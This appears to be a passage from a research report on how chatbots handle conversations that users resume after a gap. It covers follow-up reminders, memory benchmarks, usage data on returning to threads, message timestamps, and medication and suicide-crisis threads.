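The middle column matters most for a resumed thread, because a returning user nearly always has a request. GPT-4o usually handled the request without mentioning the samples. GPT-5.2 rarely left out a needed reminder, but it also gave reminders in more than half of the cases where none was needed. This was partly because every model was instructed that a reminder is better than letting the user forget. On a smaller set of tasks, stricter instructions raised GPT-5.2's silence rate from 42% to 55% but lowered its reminder rate in the middle column from 92% to 57%.

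Needless follow-ups can outnumber useful ones when few plans are still open. Suppose, for illustration, that the user has already said how the plan turned out in four out of five threads that mention one. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.2 would follow up correctly in about 18% of all these threads and needlessly in about 45%, so roughly seven in ten of its follow-ups would be needless. GPT-4o would follow up far less often, but about three-quarters of its follow-ups would still be needless.

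When asked directly about the earlier remark, GPT-4o answered correctly about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But as conversations grew to that length, the rate at which it gave reminders unprompted fell from above 90% to below 40%, so ordinary forgetting wasn't the cause of the misses.

GPT-4.1 gave 59% of the reminders about timed commitments when the user had only mentioned them, and 81% when the user had asked for a warning. Someone who wants a chatbot to ask about their exam should probably request it explicitly.

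Most of these reminders fall due within minutes or hours, and the test barely covers longer gaps. In one printed example, a user stops writing a performance review on 1 January to help a cousin with a maths problem, and reports on 12 May that the cousin now understands it. The expected reply is a reminder to get back to the review. The dates are presumably a mistake, since 131 days is implausibly long for one maths problem. But a model that treated them as correct would have good reason not to assume that the review was still unfinished, and it would lose the point for leaving out the reminder.

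*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a memory system called Pro-Memory. For each intention, it stores the goal, any condition for acting on it, whether it happens once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something new arrives, the system decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It deletes an intention when the user withdraws it, and retires a one-off intention once the assistant has acted.

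The paper gives the example of a user who planned to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two rival memory systems suggested the call too early because a related subject had come up, and one suggested it again after the user had cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, then dropped the call once the user cancelled it. On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory raised GPT-4o's score from 48% to 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 52% to 76%. Its lead over the best rival system is less certain, since with GPT-4o it was one point on a single simulated week. The lead was larger with two Claude models, but in those tests Pro-Memory had also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day.

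Bei and colleagues point out in Pro-Memory that acting on an intention doesn't show that the user's goal has been met. This distinction would be useful for a chatbot. If the model asks about the interview and the user ignores the question, it should count the question as asked and not repeat it every time the user returns, but it shouldn't assume that the interview took place.

The tests differ in whose time passes and for how long.

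| Test | Time that passes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat | Hours or days | Two people resuming a conversation |
| GapChat | 10 minutes to a year | Two people resuming, with news of their plans |
| Conversation Chronicles | A few hours to a couple of years | Two people resuming, with only a vague gap |
| TimelyChat | A minute to 24 hours | The model's own delay before answering |
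| PM-Bench | A simulated week | Acting on time during continuous activity |
| TriggerBench | Mostly minutes or hours | Reminders within a running conversation |

GapChat is the closest match to the case of the user with the exam, but its conversations are between two people chatting as equals, and neither is asking for something else, such as a recipe. The newer tests include an assistant and competing requests, but they reward reminders about things still to be done. None of them measures how often a chatbot fails to ask a returning user how something went.

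### Whether being asked helps people

The best evidence that check-ins could be useful comes from research on goals, not chatbots. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and Chang, 2016) combined 138 studies with 19,951 participants. Each study randomly assigned participants either to a programme that encouraged them to track their progress or to a comparison group.

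The programmes made people monitor themselves much more often and helped them reach their goals. The average effect on goals was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.48. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a programme would do better than one from a comparison group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their results, and when they reported them or made them public.

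A chatbot that asks "How is it going with not drinking?" is only partly comparable to these programmes, although the user does have to report and the thread keeps a record. The programmes changed how often people monitored themselves by almost two standard deviations, which is a very large effect. One question, asked when the user comes back for something else, such as a recipe, will change it far less. A programme can also prompt everyone in it, including people who are doing badly, while a chatbot that waits for the user reaches only those who come back. Someone who started drinking again in the first week may avoid the thread for that reason.

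It's also unclear whether telling a chatbot counts as reporting. Medical Xpress (2015) gives Harkin's example of a weight-loss group whose members weigh themselves in front of each other. A private chat provides little of the benefit if it comes from other people watching, but may do nearly as well if it comes from having to put the result into words. The average effects don't show which explanation is right. The findings on reporting and recording also come from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

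Once the exam is over, monitoring cannot improve the result. Asking may still be kind, and the answer may help the model give better advice, for example on whether the user needs to revise for a resit. But Harkin and colleagues did not measure either of these benefits. Their evidence fits continuing goals such as drinking less, saving money or exercising. Following up after a suicidal crisis is a separate clinical question.

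A trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign users who mention a continuing goal to a chatbot that asks about it when they return or to one that doesn't. Some months later, they would measure users' progress toward the goal, including among those who never came back.

### Why a user might not want the question

The most obvious objection is that the question intrudes. A person who failed the exam may have opened the thread to think about dinner instead. The recorded phone calls showed that people who are close often ask about each other's troubles, but the person asking has to sense when to leave a subject alone. The model has only a line of text about dinner to judge by. Putting the answer first and the question last reduces the harm, because the user gets the recipe and can ignore the question.

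Privacy depends on where the question appears. In a resumed thread the old messages are already on the screen, so a question about drinking reveals little to someone looking over the user's shoulder. A chatbot with a memory feature can also ask in a new thread. If a partner borrows the tablet to ask about train times and gets a question about staying sober, the chatbot has disclosed something the partner might never have looked for. Bei and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information among the risks of proactive assistants, along with interruptions and misread intentions, and call for user control. A sensible default would be to raise sensitive plans only in the thread where the user mentioned them.

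The third objection is that the operator may have its own motives for asking. A question at the end of a reply invites another message, which benefits an operator that earns money from heavy use. The operator may also want the information. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) gives customer-service chatbots a fact to find out. Its instructions have the model answer the user first, explain in a linking sentence why it is asking, and then ask the question. A considerate follow-up has the same form, so the user can't tell from the wording whose purpose the question serves.

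In *O1-preview chatgpt started asking me about myself*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person guesses, without evidence, that questions like these gather training data, and suggests that the resulting messages shouldn't count towards users' limits. An operator could make the innocent explanation easier to believe by having the chatbot ask once and drop the subject if the user doesn't respond, letting users turn follow-ups off in the settings, and not judging the feature by how many extra messages it produces.

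### The message about high school

Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* reports that in September 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill opened ChatGPT and found that it had apparently started a new conversation to follow up on their first week at high school. It asked how the week had gone and whether they had settled in well. When SentuBill asked whether it had just messaged first, ChatGPT replied, "Yes, I did!"

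Some readers suspected a fake, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users*. Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won’t Anymore* reports that OpenAI then confirmed that the problem was real and that the company had fixed it. The article also mentions a second user who said ChatGPT had asked about his health. OpenAI called the problem a bug, according to the title of TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature*.

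ChatGPT's "Yes, I did!" is not evidence that it checked in deliberately. The conversation began with the model's own question, so agreeing was the natural way to continue, however the question got there. Beebom attributes the question to ChatGPT's memory feature. SentuBill had mentioned starting school, and the question came at about the right time, after the first week. A friend could have sent the same message without surprising anyone, but SentuBill was startled that ChatGPT had written first.

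Some products have since begun sending unprompted messages by design. Xu and colleagues describe Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as agents that run in the background and follow up mostly on goals that users have stated outright.

Unlike a question asked when the user returns, an unprompted message can reach someone who doesn't come back. For the drinking plan, that may be the person who most needs it. The message can also arrive while it's still useful, such as the evening before the exam.

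An unprompted follow-up has disadvantages because the software knows so little when it sends the message. A user who reopens a thread has chosen the time and the device, and what they write gives a clue to their mood. A notification may light up a phone on a meeting-room table, and the user's plan may have changed. For follow-ups some way off, *Proactive AI* (2026) recommends that the system schedule a time to decide whether to write at all, rather than compose the message in advance. If the user mentions on 10 March that an exam has moved from the 12th to the 19th, a system using a message composed on 2 March will ask about an exam that hasn't happened.

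Asking when the user returns avoids most of these problems. It needs no notification, and the model can take the user's latest message into account. Unprompted messages make more sense when the user has asked for them, for example by writing "check on me every Sunday", because the user has then agreed to them and chosen the timing. For the user who wanted a dinner recipe, a short note at the end of the reply would be enough: "You mentioned a chemistry exam and an interview earlier this month. I'm happy to hear how they went, if you'd like to tell me." The note leaves out the drinking, which the user can bring up if they want to.

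## What usage data, user reports and product documents show

How much these failures matter depends on how often people return to old threads. Nobody seems to have published the share of threads that users resume after a week or a month. A few datasets provide something close to this figure, but each misses many of the longest gaps between messages.

### How often people return

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied how often ChatGPT sends people to other websites. They used web traffic from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, recorded by the measurement firm Comscore. They counted a return to a conversation after a break of more than an hour as a new session, which gave 409,133 sessions from 263,008 conversations.

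Every session after the first in a conversation is a return. Shi and colleagues also tried other cut-offs, and the right-hand column shows the number of returns for each, which is the number of sessions minus the number of conversations.

| Break that starts a new session | Sessions | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15 minutes | 449,391 | 186,383 |
| Over 30 minutes | 429,074 | 166,066 |
| Over 1 hour | 409,133 | 146,125 |
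| Over 2 hours | 391,282 | 128,274 |

People returned to a conversation after a gap of more than two hours about once for every two conversations. A few threads that people reopened daily could account for most of these returns, so the share of conversations with such a return could be anything up to 49%.

Each doubling of the cut-off removes only 18,000 to 20,000 returns. If that continued, about 64,000 returns, or half of those in the last row, would have come after more than a day. This is a guess, because the published figures stop at two hours and people sleep and work on a daily cycle. The medians don't improve the estimate much. When a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, the median gap was 13 seconds, which looks more like a page reload than a return. When it loaded another conversation in between, the median was about 82 minutes.

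These figures are based on page loads rather than messages, so they include people who reopen a thread just to reread a recipe and may miss people who type into a tab left open since last week. Shi and colleagues also built their sessions within calendar months, so a thread opened on 28 January and again on 3 February counts as two conversations and no return. If people open threads evenly through a 30-day month, a 7-day gap falls within the month 77% of the time, a 21-day gap 30% of the time, and a 31-day gap never.

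In *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2025) measured pauses between messages in 30 days of logs from an organization's internal chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5. Of 40,065 threads, 5,073 (12.7%) contained a pause of 30 minutes or more, and 372 (0.9%) contained one of more than 24 hours. Some pauses lasted several days.

The 0.9% is probably too low. The logs didn't identify threads, so Ruf and Detyniecki reconstructed them. They discarded 493 in which the text sent to the model didn't grow steadily, to allow for users who had several conversations going at once. But going back to an old thread after starting a new one could produce the same pattern. If every discarded thread included a return after more than a day, the share would rise to 2.1%. Threads from the last week of the 30-day log also had little time to be resumed.

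The share of threads here, 0.9%, is much lower than the large number of reopenings in the Comscore data would suggest. Part of the gap is surely that people reopen some old threads only to read them. An office chatbot may also attract fewer long-running personal threads than ChatGPT does.

Ruf and Detyniecki, who were looking for ways to save energy, treated a long pause as a sign that the user had moved on to something else. They suggest that software could reset a conversation automatically after a long idle time, but they admit that pauses are an unreliable sign of a new topic. In the knee thread, a reset would remove the injury from the conversation along with the expired appointment.

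*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection of 142,808 conversations that people shared publicly from five chatbots. Users took an average of 1,580 seconds (about 26 minutes) to write again after a reply from ChatGPT, and 931 seconds (about 16 minutes) after one from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Yan and colleagues calculated these averages after removing times above the 99th percentile, which would include any returns after several weeks.

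The ChatGPT average still sets a ceiling. If a set of intervals averages 1,580 seconds, the share lasting at least $T$ seconds can't exceed $1580/T$, or the average would be higher. Counting all the removed intervals as long ones gives

$$P(\text{interval} \ge T) \le 0.01 + 0.99 \times \frac{1580}{T}$$

At most 2.8% of the intervals between messages are longer than a day, and at most 1.3% are longer than a week. About four-fifths of that 1.3% comes from intervals that Yan and colleagues removed. So long gaps are a small share of intervals, at least in chats that people chose to share. The share of threads with a long gap could be higher, because a thread with 30 messages has many intervals, any of which could be long.

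*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) has better data. It uses ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The histories include an identifier for each conversation and a creation time for each message, so anyone with access to them could count the resumed threads directly, though the result would apply to fairly heavy users.

Interviews and questionnaires suggest that some people routinely keep long-lived threads. Participants in *Conversations in Space* (2026) described relying on a single thread until it grew so long that they had trouble finding earlier answers. Some then switched to another chat or started over, and lost the context they had built up. Starting over also removes stale information, but the user has to explain everything again.

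### What users describe

Users of OpenAI's community forum have repeatedly asked the company to give ChatGPT a way to track how much time passes between messages. Six of these requests from 2026 are for quite different uses.

The health example comes from proprano_lol's *Optional Timestamps / Elapsed Time Indicators in ChatGPT Conversations*, which a repost dates to 10 May. A user tries something ChatGPT suggested at 10:00 and reports the effects at 11:50. The interval shows how quickly the effects appeared, but the model doesn't receive it. Users could mention the time themselves, but proprano_lol points out that people are bad at reconstructing timelines after stress, sedation or a poor night's sleep, which is when many of them would be asking.

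*Why Time Matters For AI*, the essay with the January 2026 dating test, also reports that in a thread used to count calories, a chatbot may add yesterday's meals to today's and tell the user they are far over their goal.

People who use ChatGPT as a diary or companion have a similar problem. In *Add Time Awareness to Long-Term Conversations*, cunicorn describes sharing photos of clouds, birds and cats, then writing a few days later, "I got drunk today." The model may treat the photos as if they were from that same day, which cunicorn calls having "Order Memory" without "Time Memory". This is a fair description of a context with no timestamps.

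In *Feature Request*, smadi gives a coaching example in which the user writes, "It's still happening." Two minutes after the last reply, the message may only express frustration. After eight hours, it means the problem has continued since the user went back to ordinary life, and after three months it suggests a lasting pattern. One of smadi's requests is for the model to identify when an event has probably taken place and needs confirming. This resembles the passed-unresolved state in Su and colleagues' experiment.

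The complaint about projects describes the opposite error, in which ChatGPT overestimates how much time has passed. In *Expose Existing Message Timestamps to the Model and User*, rdarkb describes short, dense working sessions, some only twenty minutes long, in which user and model develop a whole method. ChatGPT later says that work was developed "over months", or places a discussion from the same morning "a few months ago". A model that judges elapsed time by the amount of text could make this mistake as easily as it misses a long gap, because a busy morning adds a lot of text. However, the complaint also mentions long-term memory, so the error may come from undated notes stored there.

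In a July *Feature Request*, another professional user, bazoozo_bazoozo, complains that ChatGPT can say "Come back in three hours" but can't tell whether the user returned after three minutes or three days. A separate post, also headed *Feature Request*, asks for WhatsApp-style dates and times in conversations that span days or weeks. It gives the example of a user who writes that a new games console arrives today, then that it has just arrived, and then that they have been playing for a couple of hours.

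The January test shows what a model may do when a user asks it to fill in missing times. The model moved two messages from 7 January to the 16th. It also dated three messages that really were from the 16th, getting the last one right to the minute and the other two wrong by only four minutes. If it had only the first and last times to go on, a better answer would have given those two and said that the rest were unknown.

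Posts like these are good evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory and that some people mind it. bazoozo_bazoozo says it could affect whether they keep their subscription. The posts don't show how common the problem is, because they come from people who care enough about a missing feature to request it on a forum, and some of their examples are illustrations rather than accounts of something ChatGPT did.

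User reports can undercount these errors as well as overcount them. In Su and colleagues' experiment, most of the bad replies gave a plausible plan with no sign of the error. A user who gets such a reply may never notice the error, or may blame themselves for wording the question badly.

Users also have little basis for saying why an error happened. rdarkb argues that the times exist, since ChatGPT shows some in its interface and includes them in exported conversations, but that they don't reach the model. The times do exist, and Yan and colleagues found one for 99.97% of the ChatGPT turns in their collection. But rdarkb infers from wrong answers that the model doesn't receive them, and models can give wrong answers about time even when the date is in their input.

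### What the makers say their models receive

Of the three big makers, Anthropic is the most open about how its models are given the date. Its *System prompts* page says that Claude's website and apps give the model the current date "at the start of every conversation". In a 2025 copy of the page, the second line of the Claude Opus 4 prompt reads "The current date is", followed by a placeholder that the software fills in.

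The phrase "at the start" could mean two things. The software may insert the date once, when the thread begins, so a user who returns later gets a model that still has the old date. Or it may insert the current date at the top of the context with each new message, which leaves the old messages undated. A user can get some idea of which applies by reopening an old thread and asking for today's date, although a correct answer might also come from a clock tool.

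Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (9 November 2026), opens with product information where the older prompt had the date. Moving the date lower would fit Anthropic's advice to developers to keep the beginning of a prompt unchanged. But a date could also come from text that Anthropic doesn't publish. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Claude's description of its context, in which blocks of instructions on memory, past chats and other features follow the published prompt. A model's account of its instructions isn't fully reliable, but Willison also concludes that important parts remain unpublished. The published prompts therefore don't rule out that Claude receives message times.

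ChatGPT evidently has the current date and time in at least some new chats, because OpenAI's own examples of its replies include them. But it may not know when the user sent each earlier message. OpenAI staff replied to the requests on the forum by saying they would pass the idea on, and in July one said the team could log rdarkb's post as a feature request. These replies suggest the feature didn't exist then, though forum staff may not know every detail of what the model receives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 21 September to 30 October cover dozens of changes, but none of the entries mentions giving the model message times.

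Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable statement about the Gemini app, or to have documented whether a resumed thread contains today's date. Yan and colleagues found no times for individual turns on shared Gemini or Claude pages, but the companies may give their models times that these pages don't display.

### OpenAI's June 2026 memory update

OpenAI has publicly addressed a related problem, which is that a chatbot's saved memories go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the original version of ChatGPT's memory feature, from April 2024, saved individual notes, mostly when the user asked, and that these tended to go stale. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also drawn on past chats to write notes without being asked. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new version, starting with paying users in the United States. It does this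 on a larger scale and lets users read and correct a summary of the result.

One of the three stated goals is to "stay current over time". In OpenAI's example, the memory before July is that the user is going to Singapore. Once the trip ends, the process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT can go back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

OpenAI shows two replies to a request for take-out "tonight". With an outdated memory, ChatGPT says it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that are open all night. With the new memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California for Saturday 30 May. In California, it is 2:19 on Saturday afternoon when it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore. If OpenAI produced the two examples at about the same time, ChatGPT had the right time in the bad reply but converted it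 for the wrong city, because its memory of the user's location was out of date.

The Singapore note could also be wrong, because a plan to travel in July doesn't show that the user went. If they cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, "You went to Singapore" is false, and the error is harder to spot than an outdated plan because the note looks like a record of something that happened. Unless a later chat confirms the trip, "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer. OpenAI doesn't explain how the process distinguishes trips that happened from trips that didn't.

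OpenAI says its test for this goal measures whether ChatGPT responds correctly when the passage of time changes the right answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the new one, while recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. The error rate on the time test therefore fell by about half, but a quarter of the replies were still wrong. The score doesn't separate replies that treat a past event as upcoming from those that wrongly assume it took place. OpenAI also wrote and ran the test itself, and describes it in only one sentence.

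None of this puts a date on the messages inside a thread. The notes exist mainly so that a new chat doesn't have to start from nothing. When a user reopens an old thread, it still contains the original messages, including "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." If ChatGPT also receives the revised note, the model has two conflicting statements and must infer that the undated one is older. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, models sometimes chose the outdated one. The update may still help, since a dated note gives the model something to compare the old message with.

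The update shows that OpenAI's software can use message dates. The background process needs the approximate date of a message to turn "July" into "July 2026" or to detect that "next Saturday" has passed. So if a thread lacks timestamps, it can't be because the dates are unavailable.

### Why a maker might leave timestamps out

In their replies to these forum posts, OpenAI's staff gave no reason for leaving out message times. The closest they came was in a reply to smadi, who had asked for derived information such as "elapsed time since the previous user message" rather than raw timestamps. The employee said the team would log the request as one that avoids "exposing raw activity data", which repeats smadi's own condition and doesn't explain what OpenAI does now.

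Anthropic says that changeable dates near the top of a prompt make prompt caching fail. A timestamp attached to a message wouldn't cause this problem, because the time someone sent the message never changes. The timestamp would be the same in every later request and the cached copy would stay usable, so caching isn't a reason to omit it.

Timestamps would lengthen a conversation only slightly, though outsiders sometimes guess that the extra text would cost too much. In Yan and colleagues' collection, an average ChatGPT exchange has about 142 tokens from the user and 1,230 from the model. If a timestamp takes 15 tokens, adding one to each user message would lengthen the thread by about 1%, so rdarkb's claim that timestamps would need no more tokens isn't quite true.

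Privacy is another guess, and bazoozo_bazoozo proposes making the feature optional for that reason. OpenAI already stores the times, so passing them to the model would give the company no new information. Users might still dislike a chatbot that remarks that they are awake at three in the morning or haven't opened their diary for a month. An operator could avoid some of this by giving the model only the elapsed time, as smadi suggests, and not the time of day. Rounding it to whole days would reveal even less, but it would hide information that matters in health tracking, such as the hours between doses.

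A more practical reason, again only a guess, is that timestamps alone may not improve the replies enough. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought a lookup was pointless, and Das had to train his models to leave out unnecessary checks. An operator that added timestamps to every thread might get more comments about elapsed time from people continuing a story or a recipe, while some models still prepared users for appointments that were over. That would be a reason to train and test a model with timestamps before adding them to everyone's conversations.

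## Health and crisis conversations resumed later

Almost every fact in a medical thread can change while the user is away. Suppose that on 2 March 2026 a woman tells a chatbot that she has started taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, at 10 mg a day. She mentions headaches, a normal kidney test and a rash she once got from penicillin, and says she isn't pregnant. On 1 June, 91 days later, she reopens the thread and writes, "My back is really sore. Is ibuprofen OK with my tablets?"

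| What she said on 2 March | What may be true on 1 June | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| She has headaches | The headaches have gone | Advice about them is no longer needed |
| She takes 10 mg a day | Her doctor has doubled the dose or changed the drug | "My tablets" now means something else |
| Her kidney test was normal | A newer test was worse | Ibuprofen and lisinopril together can harm the kidneys |
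| She isn't pregnant | She is pregnant | Lisinopril can harm a developing baby, and doctors generally advise against ibuprofen too |
| Penicillin gives her a rash | This is still true | It matters the next time she needs an antibiotic |

A model relying on the March facts might say that an occasional ibuprofen is probably fine but could raise her blood pressure. If she conceived soon after 2 March, she would be about 15 weeks pregnant in June, counted from her last period. The model's answer could therefore be wrong about the ibuprofen and, worse, leave out the lisinopril.

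A better reply would begin, "Before you take any, could you be pregnant? And are you still on 10 mg of lisinopril, with no new kidney results since March?" The pregnancy question comes first because a mistake about pregnancy could do the most harm.

A doctor would do much the same. Return visits usually start with a question about what has changed, and someone checks the medicine list against what the patient actually takes, including anything she bought without a prescription. Hospitals call this check medication reconciliation. Without it, the list may still include a drug she stopped a month ago or leave out painkillers she takes. The doctor can also measure her blood pressure and order another test, but a chatbot usually has only her answers to go on, so it will probably miss the mistake if it doesn't ask.

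### Facts that expire and facts that last

It would also be a mistake for the model to distrust everything old, because it would then disregard a user's earlier report of a rash from penicillin. *MedGraph* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for medical chatbots that handles each kind of fact differently. The system treats a record of a medicine or diagnosis as current until a newer one replaces it, then keeps the old record with an end date. A blood-pressure reading remains true for the day it was taken, whatever later readings show. The system puts allergies and other safety facts in a profile that accompanies every question, and it never removes them.

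Never removing an allergy is cautious, but it leaves no way to correct a mistaken one. The rule for medicines is the weak point after a gap, because if a question names no date, MedGraph supplies its latest record, which in the June thread is still 10 mg.

The patient profile begins with the date of the latest session, so a model that also had today's date could calculate that its medicine list was 91 days old. That would be a reason to check the list before relying on it.

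*ECHO* (2026), which describes another health assistant, warns that outdated dosage records could lead to dangerous advice. To prevent this, the assistant replaces old facts with new ones, so it has the same weakness as MedGraph after a gap.

### What tests of medical memory measure

*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots keep up with a patient whose condition changes. The researchers created 20 synthetic patients with chronic diseases, based on real cases, and generated about 100 conversations for each, covering a year of illness. Medical professionals checked the material. The test questions the model after every ten conversations, so the right answer can change during the year.

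With the full history in its context, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76.6% of questions about the patient's latest state or how it had changed. The score fell to 65.8% when the researchers mixed in about 200 more conversations per patient, on general health topics or on behalf of relatives.

The model did worse when it had to write a recommendation that respected the patient's circumstances, such as an allergy or a tight budget. It got 43.6% right with the clean history and 25.6% with the cluttered one. These questions differ from the earlier ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the STALE test also found that models were better at stating a change than at planning around it.

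Wang and colleagues' medical test also included 12 systems that store notes or retrieve passages instead of reading the whole history. Depending on the system, 60% to 92% of the errors were confident wrong answers, and in the rest the model declined to answer. In the June thread, it would be safer for the chatbot to say that the March information might be out of date.

Zhang and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers on this test, 30 from each of five memory systems, to find out where such errors come from. In 24 of them, the evidence given to the model contained only an outdated state or left the current one unclear. In one example, a system missed a patient's September measurement of how far they could walk and answered from an older one. In 18 cases, the evidence lacked a safety fact that the answer needed, such as an allergy to an antibiotic.

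A far more common problem, found in 108 of the 150 cases, was that the evidence included someone else's health details. This is partly because the test deliberately adds conversations about relatives, and the presence of a father's medicine doesn't prove that it caused the error. Still, families share accounts, so before a chatbot rechecks a user's blood-pressure tablets, it should be sure they belong to that user.

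With GPT models, MedGraph averaged 51.9% across the six kinds of question, against 41.4% for the best rival. On questions about the latest state it scored 61%, slightly below the 63% of Mem0, a simpler system. With an open model from Alibaba, it won on those questions, 69% to 51%. Keeping dated chains of records evidently helps with medical history in general, but its advantage on questions about the latest state depends on the model.

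Like STALE, both papers test only changes that leave some trace in the record, so a high score wouldn't show that a chatbot would ask about pregnancy in the June thread. A test for this could use the method of the health-check experiment and vary only the date of return. It would score a reply higher for rechecking the dose and pregnancy status, and lower for asking her to confirm the penicillin rash every time.

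A chatbot can also rely on outdated medical knowledge as well as old patient details. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed and found that eight popular models did better on the older answers. So even if a model asks the woman what has changed and gets her current dose right, it could still apply guidance that doctors have dropped.

### Two opposite errors after a crisis

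Suppose that on 2 March a man tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about suicide. The chatbot responds with concern and gives him the number of a crisis line. On 23 March he reopens the thread and asks for help with a job application.

One error is for the model to overlook what he said earlier and help with the application without mentioning it. The error matters even more if his new message contains a remark that sounds harmless alone but worrying after the earlier one.

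The opposite error is to treat him as if he is still in the same crisis. If the messages have no dates, his statement looks as recent as his question, so the model may set the application aside and repeat its emergency advice, even though he may have been well for two weeks. Someone who gets that reaction to an ordinary request may stop telling the chatbot how he feels, which would make the first error more likely next time.

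The chatbot can avoid both by agreeing to help and asking about the present: "Yes, let's work on the application. On 2 March you told me you'd been thinking about suicide. How have you been since then, and are you having any of those thoughts now?" This reply acknowledges what he said and when, without assuming how he is now. If his new message already suggests danger, his safety should come before the application.

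The chatbot should ask this question near the start of its reply, though a follow-up about a chemistry exam can come last, because missing a warning would do far more harm than asking an unwelcome question.

### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

Most older research measured suicidal thoughts months or years apart, which can't show whether a statement still describes someone the next day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) prompted people by smartphone four times a day, four to eight hours apart. Each time, people rated how strongly they wanted and intended to kill themselves at that moment and how well they could resist the urge.

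The first study followed 54 adults for 28 days. All had attempted suicide in the previous year, and the researchers recruited them through Reddit forums. The second followed 36 psychiatric inpatients during hospital stays that averaged about ten days. Together, the two groups gave 3,540 sets of ratings.

In both studies, more than a quarter of ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how much that person's scores usually varied. In the first study, 94.1% of people had at least one change that large, as did everyone in the second. A standard deviation can be small for someone whose scores hardly move, so the change in points gives a better sense of size. Consecutive ratings in the first study typically differed by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 12.

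The ratings weren't random, however. A person who scored above their own average tended to be above it at the next rating too, by about 0.40 times as much. If $\mu$ is the person's average and $x_0$ is today's score, and the same fraction carries over each time, the expected score $k$ ratings later is

$$x_k = \mu + 0.40^k\,(x_0 - \mu)$$

If someone who averages 3 reports a 9, their expected score is 5.4 at the next rating and about 4 at the one after. By the fourth, roughly a day later, it is about 3.2, and only 3% of the original rise remains.

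This is a rough extrapolation from a 28-day study. It describes an average, and some people will stay at 9 for days. A person's usual level can also shift over several weeks, for example as depression lifts or deepens, and the study was too short to show much about that.

The calculation does help separate two things a chatbot might take from an old message. One is how the man felt on 2 March, which is a very weak guide to how he feels on 23 March. The other is that he is someone who has had suicidal thoughts, which is slower to change. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 53% of the variation in the first study and 67% in the second.

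Kleiman and colleagues also measured hopelessness and loneliness in both studies, and feeling like a burden in the first. All of these tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were strong. But once the researchers accounted for a person's current suicidal thoughts, none of them predicted the next rating of those thoughts, only hours later. If researchers with several ratings a day can't forecast the next few hours this way, a model has to ask how someone is now rather than try to infer it from a three-week-old message.

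Even if the model asks about suicidal thoughts, the man's answer can miss some of them. Kleiman and Nock, reviewing studies of this kind, describe such thoughts as typically episodic, with a quick onset and short duration. On 23 March, the man could truthfully say he feels fine despite having had a bad night on the 15th. If the model asks about the whole period, he may still leave that night out. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, a study of adolescents, found that participants were more likely to under-report thoughts afterwards if the thoughts had been less frequent or less intense. A truthful "no, not now" also doesn't rule out suicidal thoughts next week.

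Participants in both of Kleiman and colleagues' studies were at high risk, and those in the first were mostly women in their twenties. Many people who mention suicide to a chatbot have never made an attempt, and their thoughts may follow a different pattern. The studies also measured suicidal thoughts rather than whether people acted on them, which is the outcome that matters most.

### What checking back achieves

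Clinicians have run large trials of follow-up after a suicidal crisis. The best-known trial used safety planning, in which the patient and a clinician write down the patient's warning signs, ways to cope, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. Someone then phones to see how the patient is doing.

According to Psychiatric News (2018), Barbara Stanley and colleagues tested safety planning with follow-up calls in nine emergency departments for American military veterans. The trial included 1,640 adults who came in during a suicidal crisis but didn't need to stay in hospital. Five departments offered the planning and calls, and four continued their usual care. Over the next six months, patients at the five departments were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behavior than those at the other four, according to *Mental health app crisis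 support assessment framework*. They were also about twice as likely to attend at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

The hospital determined which care a patient received, so other differences between the hospitals might explain part of the result. Two other trials provide further evidence, though each tested a slightly different programme.

| Trial | People | How they came to get the programme | Main result |
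|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley, 2018 | 1,640 veterans' emergency patients | Five hospitals offered it and four didn't | About 45% less likely to show suicidal behavior over six months |
| ED-SAFE, 2017 | Nearly 1,400 emergency patients | Hospitals moved from usual care to the programme | 30% fewer suicide attempts |
| SPIRIT, 2025 | 655 people released from jail | Random assignment | 42% fewer suicide events over a year |

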